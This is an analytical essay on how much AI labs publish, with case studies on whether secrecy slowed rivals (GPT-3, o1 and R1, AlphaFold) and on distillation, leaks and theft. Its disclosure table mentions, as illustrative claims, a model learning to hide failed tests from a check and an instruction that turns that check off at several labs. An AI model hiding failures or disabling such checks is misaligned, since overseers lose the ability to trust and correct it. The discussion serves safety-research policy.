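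Cotra thinks it is very difficult for labs to exchange detailed evidence privately, for social and legal reasons. Competition law makes companies wary of discussing their plans with one another, and an employee who helps a rival may have to justify it to colleagues. As a result, labs mostly learn about one another's safety work from publications. Private sharing also leaves out developers who aren't part of the exchange.

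Labs can test one another's models without exchanging training details, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. According to VentureBeat, Anthropic said such tests work better when organisations compare findings, because no single team can think of every useful scenario. More recently, the two companies came close to a deal to stress-test each other's AI, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI*. A rival's researchers have the skills to find faults and little reason to play them down. But they can examine only how a model behaves, so they can't check claims about how it was trained. They may also be tempted to choose tests that favour their own model.

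### Matching the level of disclosure to the claim

Labs often discuss disclosure as though one level had to suit a whole report. It makes more sense to choose a level for each claim, starting with full publication and moving down only as far as necessary. The levels form a ladder, which includes the delayed release that Navaie proposes in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*. The lab with the long-project model might place its claims like this:

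| What the lab does with the evidence | A claim that belongs there | Who can check the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes all of it | An older, open model can learn to hide failed tests | Anyone with enough computing power |
| Publishes it with marked cuts | The check misses 8% of hidden failures in the new model | Readers can check the reasoning but can't repeat the test |
| Withholds it until a set date and logs what is missing | A change to the new training method stops the hiding | Anyone, after the release |
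| Shows it to independent reviewers | AI is speeding up the lab's research by less than a factor of two | The reviewers, who publish their verdict |
| Shares it only with people who can fix the problem | A certain instruction turns off the check at several labs | Those labs' safety teams |

Outside reviewers should check the claim about research speed because the public has a strong interest in whether it is true, but publishing the evidence would reveal a lot to rivals about the lab's position. The lab should still publish its estimate, with the range. If the reviewers think the range is wrong, they can say so without describing the evidence, as METR did when it suggested "roughly two".

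A claim can move up the ladder as its evidence becomes less useful to rivals. Once a lab has replaced a model and rivals have matched it, the lab has little reason to keep hiding the old model's efficiency figure, and other researchers could use the figure to check the reviewers' judgment. Navaie's log would help because it includes a date for reconsidering each restriction. The instruction that turns off the check could move up as soon as the affected labs have fixed the flaw, which might take only a few weeks.

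Some claims may not fit anywhere on the ladder because the lab won't show anyone the evidence. For instance, a lab might say that private tests prove its new model never hides a failure, but refuse to let even METR see the tests. The lab can use those tests in its own decisions, but regulators and customers should give the claim no more weight than any other company's unsupported praise of its product.

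## Finding out whether followers were slowed

Labs rarely offer evidence that withholding research slows their rivals. Outsiders can partly test whether it does, because the release dates and benchmark scores of rivals' models are public.

### What a fair test needs

Suppose a leader announces a capability, keeps the method private, and a follower matches the result *M* months later. Even with the full recipe, the follower would have needed some time, *P*, to copy the method and train a model. Secrecy therefore cost it *M* − *P* months, and a fair test needs four things:

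1. a method the leader really withheld, with a record of what it disclosed;
2. the date of the announcement;
3. the date on which a particular follower matched the result on comparable tests;
4. an estimate of *P*, which is always a guess because full publication didn't happen.

*M* is the longest delay that leaving the method out of the announcement can have caused the follower. It doesn't include any months in which the leader kept the whole project quiet.

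The known cases probably overrepresent failed secrecy, because successful secrecy is harder to detect. If no follower ever matched a secret method, there is no catch-up date from which to calculate the delay. If the leader never announced the method, outsiders don't know there was anything to match.

### After GPT-3

OpenAI's May 2020 paper on GPT-3 explained the design and most of the settings, but the company withheld the weights and the training software. Seven months later, DeepMind finished training Gopher, which beat the best earlier results, including GPT-3's, on 81% of the tasks in DeepMind's comparison. Google took about 18 months to produce a model that surpassed GPT-3. Researchers elsewhere couldn't get the weights of an equivalent model until Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, 23 months after the paper, and they had to apply for access to the full model.

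These followers could all read the same paper, so what OpenAI left out can't alone explain why one took seven months and another took 23. DeepMind was already scaling up its language models, while Google doesn't seem to have made doing so a priority.

Meta benefited from waiting. Its final training run cost about $1.7 million, compared with about $12 million for OpenAI's, mainly because newer chips did the same work more cheaply. Meta could also use software that NVIDIA had improved in the meantime, which partly made up for not having OpenAI's unpublished GPT-3 code. Cottier thought that having the code would have saved Meta only about two weeks.

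GPT-3 is a weak test of whether withholding a recipe slows followers, because OpenAI published most of the recipe. It is better evidence about withholding weights, because for almost two years people who couldn't afford to train such a model had to use one on its owner's terms.

### From o1 to R1

OpenAI withheld much more when it announced its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) disclosed the use of reinforcement learning but not the training tasks, the rewards or the algorithm. Its charts showed that accuracy on a mathematics exam rose with more training and with more time to think. OpenAI published a few complete examples of the model's written reasoning but showed users only summaries. Its reasons included "competitive advantage" and wanting to monitor the reasoning without training it to look acceptable to users.

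Four months later, in January 2025, DeepSeek released R1 with its weights and a description of the method. The table compares the scores in OpenAI's announcement with R1's scores in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, a mathematics exam | 74.4% | 79.8% |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 77.3% | 71.5% |
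| Codeforces, a programming rating | 1,673 | 2,029 |

Each company ran its own tests, and the programming ratings in particular may not be comparable. The difference in mathematics is less than one question on a 15-question exam. R1 was roughly as good as o1 at these tasks, but it may not have been as good at others.

#### Independent work or imitation?

DeepSeek's training algorithm was its own. It had published the algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in early 2024, months before OpenAI announced o1. For each question, the model writes a group of answers and each receives a reward *r*. The algorithm then calculates how much better or worse each answer is than the rest of its group:

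*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Training makes answers with a positive *A* more likely and those with a negative *A* less likely. If 4 of 16 answers are right, and right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, each right answer has an *A* of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Comparing answers within the group removes the need for the second network that an older algorithm uses to estimate how good an answer is.

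*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an experimental version, R1-Zero, that learned to reason without worked examples. DeepSeek started with its own base model and rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the right place. Training ran for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, or about 5.3 million attempts. The model's score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its reasoning grew much longer.

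For the final R1, DeepSeek added written examples, mainly to make the reasoning easier to read. Copied material could most easily have entered at this stage, but the model's mathematical skill doesn't seem to have come from these examples. An early version trained on a few thousand of them scored only 59.0% on AIME, and the score rose to 74.0% after reinforcement learning.

This makes it unlikely that DeepSeek built R1 mainly by copying o1's reasoning, most of which it couldn't see. But DeepSeek may still have trained the base model on answers from OpenAI's models, either by collecting them on purpose or by picking them up from the web. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions an analysis of the words and phrases that models tend to use, which could suggest that DeepSeek trained some models on OpenAI's outputs and later switched to Google's, but it says it is unclear how much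 weight the analysis deserves. DeepSeek also learned from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, and this may have been the most valuable thing it got from OpenAI.

#### What OpenAI's secrecy cost DeepSeek

Leaving the method out of the o1 announcement delayed DeepSeek by four months at most. If DeepSeek would have needed two months to copy the method from a full paper and train a model, the delay was about two months. It could have been close to zero, because DeepSeek may have been working on something similar before September. OpenAI's total lead was probably longer than four months, since it must have had a working version of o1 for some time before the announcement.

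When a rival matched a result also depends on what counts as matching it. Epoch AI has heard by word of mouth that Anthropic rebuilt a reasoning model within about two weeks of o1's announcement, but nostalgebraist thinks Anthropic took about a year to get the full benefit of this kind of training. Both could be right, because a lab can get a method working long before it gets the best results from it.

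### Rebuilding AlphaFold

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold models, which predict the shapes of proteins, are useful cases because the company withheld different things each time. In late 2020 it presented AlphaFold 2's results and broad design, but not the exact architecture or how it trained the model. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came fairly close in about seven months. The team's model, RoseTTAFold, scored about 80 on a measure of how well predicted shapes match real ones, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2.

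DeepMind published the full method on the day RoseTTAFold's paper came out, so nobody knows how long the RoseTTAFold team would have needed to close the remaining gap without it. Part of the gap may have been due to computation rather than secrecy, because the academics used roughly half as much as DeepMind. Still, this is the best evidence here that withholding a method can slow a skilled group, even one that knows the method in outline.

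AlphaFold 3 followed in May 2024. It also predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, such as DNA and possible drugs. DeepMind published a detailed outline of the algorithm without the code or weights, and let people use the model through a website with daily limits. Many scientists objected. The company released the code that November and let academics apply for the weights.

By then outsiders had rebuilt much of it. The start-up Chai Discovery released Chai-1 in September, four months after AlphaFold 3. The company reported that Chai-1 succeeded on 77% of a standard set of tests for fitting small molecules into proteins, compared with 76% for AlphaFold 3. A team at MIT released another model, Boltz-1, in November, along with its training code. Withholding the code and weights therefore delayed capable teams by a few months at most. But these teams worked from the published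 outline, so their speed doesn't show how quickly they could have rebuilt a method that DeepMind had kept entirely secret.

### How far behind followers are now

Most current estimates measure how long ago the leaders released a model as good as a follower's newest one. Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute does it for hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that the American testing centre CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with leading US models. The October 2026 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its findings.

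| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and US models since 2023, general ability | 7 months on average (4–14) |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 3 months |
| Digital Watch, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and US models, general ability | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 4–7 months |
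| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, hacking | 6–7 months |

The estimated lag depends on the choice of tests. The forum post *How far behind are open models?* puts open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Private tests are probably a better guide, because developers can't train for them.

Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026, shows how hard it can be to tell whether followers were slowed. On the 35 tests Moonshot published, it beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Two months earlier, Amodei had put China six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous hacking skills, and Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) presents Kimi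 K3 as a sign of how quickly an American lead can shrink. But the government testers' *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it "significantly below" the newest frontier models at hacking, so its general scores don't refute Amodei's estimate.

These estimates are also based on past progress, so they equal the leader's current lead only if the follower keeps up its past pace. They leave out the stronger models that leaders are using internally.

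### The gap since labs became more secretive

On one set of four tests, followers caught up faster after OpenAI stopped describing its models in March 2023. If withholding papers had a large effect, they should have fallen further behind. According to SemiAnalysis, open models didn't match GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024, more than a year after its release. DeepSeek V3 then roughly matched GPT-4o in December 2024, seven months after GPT-4o came out.

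The evidence since then is mixed. Epoch AI's average gap for open models grew from three months to four between October 2025 and May 2026. The extra month could reflect tighter secrecy, but it could also be noise, because the gap was 8 points on Epoch AI's index and the uncertainty range for GPT-5.5 alone is about 11 points wide (155 to 166). In hacking, AISI found that the gap had shrunk to between four and seven months, after being six to ten months through most of 2025. Epoch AI's later figure of six to seven months comes from different tests, so it doesn't show that the gap has started to grow again.

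Followers might have caught up even faster if leaders had kept publishing, so none of this proves that secrecy had no effect. But any effect was too small to outweigh everything else that was helping followers.

### Could chips explain the whole gap?

Followers also have far less computing power. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. If a follower's effective compute grows ninefold a year, as in the earlier example, the follower needs about 12.6 months (ln 10 / ln 9 years) to make up a tenfold disadvantage. At fifteenfold growth, it needs about ten months.

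On this rough calculation, a shortage of chips could explain the whole observed gap without any effect from secrecy. Followers are closer than their chips alone would suggest, so they must be making up some of the difference in other ways. The calculation assumes that a tenfold gap in total spending means a tenfold gap in training, which may not be true for every model.

MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more computation on experiments than on their final training runs, which hints that secrecy does make more work for followers. Epoch AI takes this as evidence that copying the leaders hasn't spared the two companies the computation needed to find out what works. Complete recipes might have spared them some of it, though they would still have needed experiments to develop their own ideas.

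### What followers can learn without the papers

#### Training on a rival's answers

Followers can partly catch up through distillation. In September 2026, US security agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The Next Web reported that the agencies named six firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, which found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to mainstream industrial use. In one project from November 2024, two months after OpenAI announced o1 and hid its reasoning, university researchers in Shanghai trained one of Alibaba's models on about 5,000 selected answers from o1.

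Distillation isn't illegal, and developers elsewhere use it too. OpenAI's terms restrict the use of its models' output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's require permission. At a meeting in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. They said they were open to acting if it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but made no firm commitments. Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers have also built products on Chinese open models.

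People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason they have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Neither side is neutral, and Reuters' documents show that distillation is common but don't show how many months it saves.

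Epoch AI's best guess is that distillation can cut the computation a follower needs severalfold, though it calls the evidence patchy. Getting enough data isn't much of an obstacle. DeepSeek trained small models to imitate R1 with about 4 billion tokens, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude, if Anthropic's accusations are right and the exchanges were of typical length.

A threefold saving would save about six months for a follower whose effective compute grows ninefold a year. It would reduce a tenfold disadvantage to about 3.3-fold, leaving the follower six to seven months behind. That gap is close to several of the estimates in the table, although such rough inputs could easily have given a different answer. The six months saved is also more than the 3.8 months that a method halving the cost of training would save. A lab that withholds such a method but sells access to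 its best model may therefore help followers more than withholding the method slows them.

Distillation can't fully replace research. Followers still need large-scale reinforcement learning to get good at a wide range of tasks, and a small model can't store all the knowledge in a large one. Leaders can also hide a model's reasoning, look for customers collecting answers in bulk, or keep their strongest models to themselves. These measures would do more to stop distillation than cutting pages from a paper.

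#### People, leaks and theft

Staff who change employers probably help rivals in the same city more than rivals abroad. Researchers leave leading labs for smaller ones, but Epoch AI points out that many also move the other way. It estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Most Chinese AI researchers who join American institutions stay there. Job changes may therefore spread secrets among the leading labs more than they help Chinese followers catch up.

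Leaks can reveal that a project exists long before a company announces it. A journalist seems to have described OpenAI's image generator DALL-E, or an early version of it, eleven months before its launch. A rumour like that may be enough to make a rival start its own project, even though it doesn't explain how to build the system.

Theft is the hardest to assess of the ways a follower could catch up. In 2022 Nova DasSarma, who worked on security at Anthropic, couldn't think of a known case of a stolen model, but added that any victim would have kept quiet. If a follower suddenly caught up using stolen files, outsiders would probably attribute its progress to good research.

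#### Followers that publish

One follower that publishes can undo a leader's secrecy for everyone else. DeepSeek released R1 along with smaller models trained on R1's answers. One with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME, slightly below o1. Four months after OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, anyone could download a model that reasoned nearly as well about AIME problems and read every step of its reasoning.

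Leaders can learn from such papers too, and they have more chips to apply what they learn. A lab that withholds its own methods while reading DeepSeek's could extend its lead even if its secrets are no better than DeepSeek's. This advantage would disappear if followers stopped publishing in response.

#### Finding the method independently

A follower may not need other labs' secrets to catch up. Magic, a small American company, reports in *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) that its way of pretraining models needs less than a tenth of the computation used by leading open-weight models. It says it matched DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model with about a fiftieth of the computation, for roughly $500,000. It credits tens of separate changes to the architecture, training and data, but hasn't explained what they are.

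This is Magic's account of its own work. Magic measured how well models predict text that it had kept out of its training data, including its own code and private code from other start-ups. A partner company checked the scores of the open models, but outsiders can't test Magic's models because it hasn't released them. The estimated saving ranges from 15-fold to 127-fold across the main comparisons, depending on the text and the rival model.

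Better prediction doesn't guarantee a better finished product either. After a short period of reinforcement learning, Magic's largest model solved 72% of a set of hard mathematics problems. DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 65%, Kimi K3 75% and GPT-6 Astra 100%, though those three models had probably received far more reinforcement learning.

If Magic's figures are right, a company with few chips can find large savings without the leading labs' private recipes. The figures don't show that Magic has caught up with those labs, whose base models it couldn't test. Magic also describes early failures in late 2024 and nearly two years of work since then, and a leader's full recipe might have spared it much of that time. Its account is therefore evidence that secrecy can't stop a determined follower but may slow one down considerably.

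### Which followers lose time

Once the leader has announced a capability, withholding the recipe seems to delay a strong lab with plenty of chips by weeks or a few months. Anthropic's reported two weeks is hearsay, and DeepSeek's four months is an upper limit, but neither fits the idea that a secret recipe protects a lead for years. As with GPT-3, such labs probably gain more from learning that an approach works than from the details.

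Skilled groups with few chips probably lose more. RoseTTAFold's developers still hadn't matched AlphaFold 2 after seven months, and Magic took almost two years to reach the results it reports. These groups are usually the least likely to overtake a leader, so slowing them does little to protect its lead. They include universities, which do much of the research that could make other labs' models safer.

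Secrecy may work best for methods that outsiders can't see, such as a way of choosing training data that makes a model slightly better at everything. The cases here provide little evidence about these methods, because labs don't announce them and a follower may never learn that it has matched one.

Outside evaluators could help fill this gap. A group such as METR, which has examined several labs, could record when each lab first used a particular method and publish only the number of months between those dates. With enough methods, it could compare the delays for methods the first lab published with the delays for those it kept secret. The comparison would need to allow for labs' tendency to keep their most valuable methods secret, but it would come much closer to measuring *P* than release dates can. The labs would have to let the same evaluators work at more than one company, and Anthropic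 and OpenAI have discussed forbidding this.
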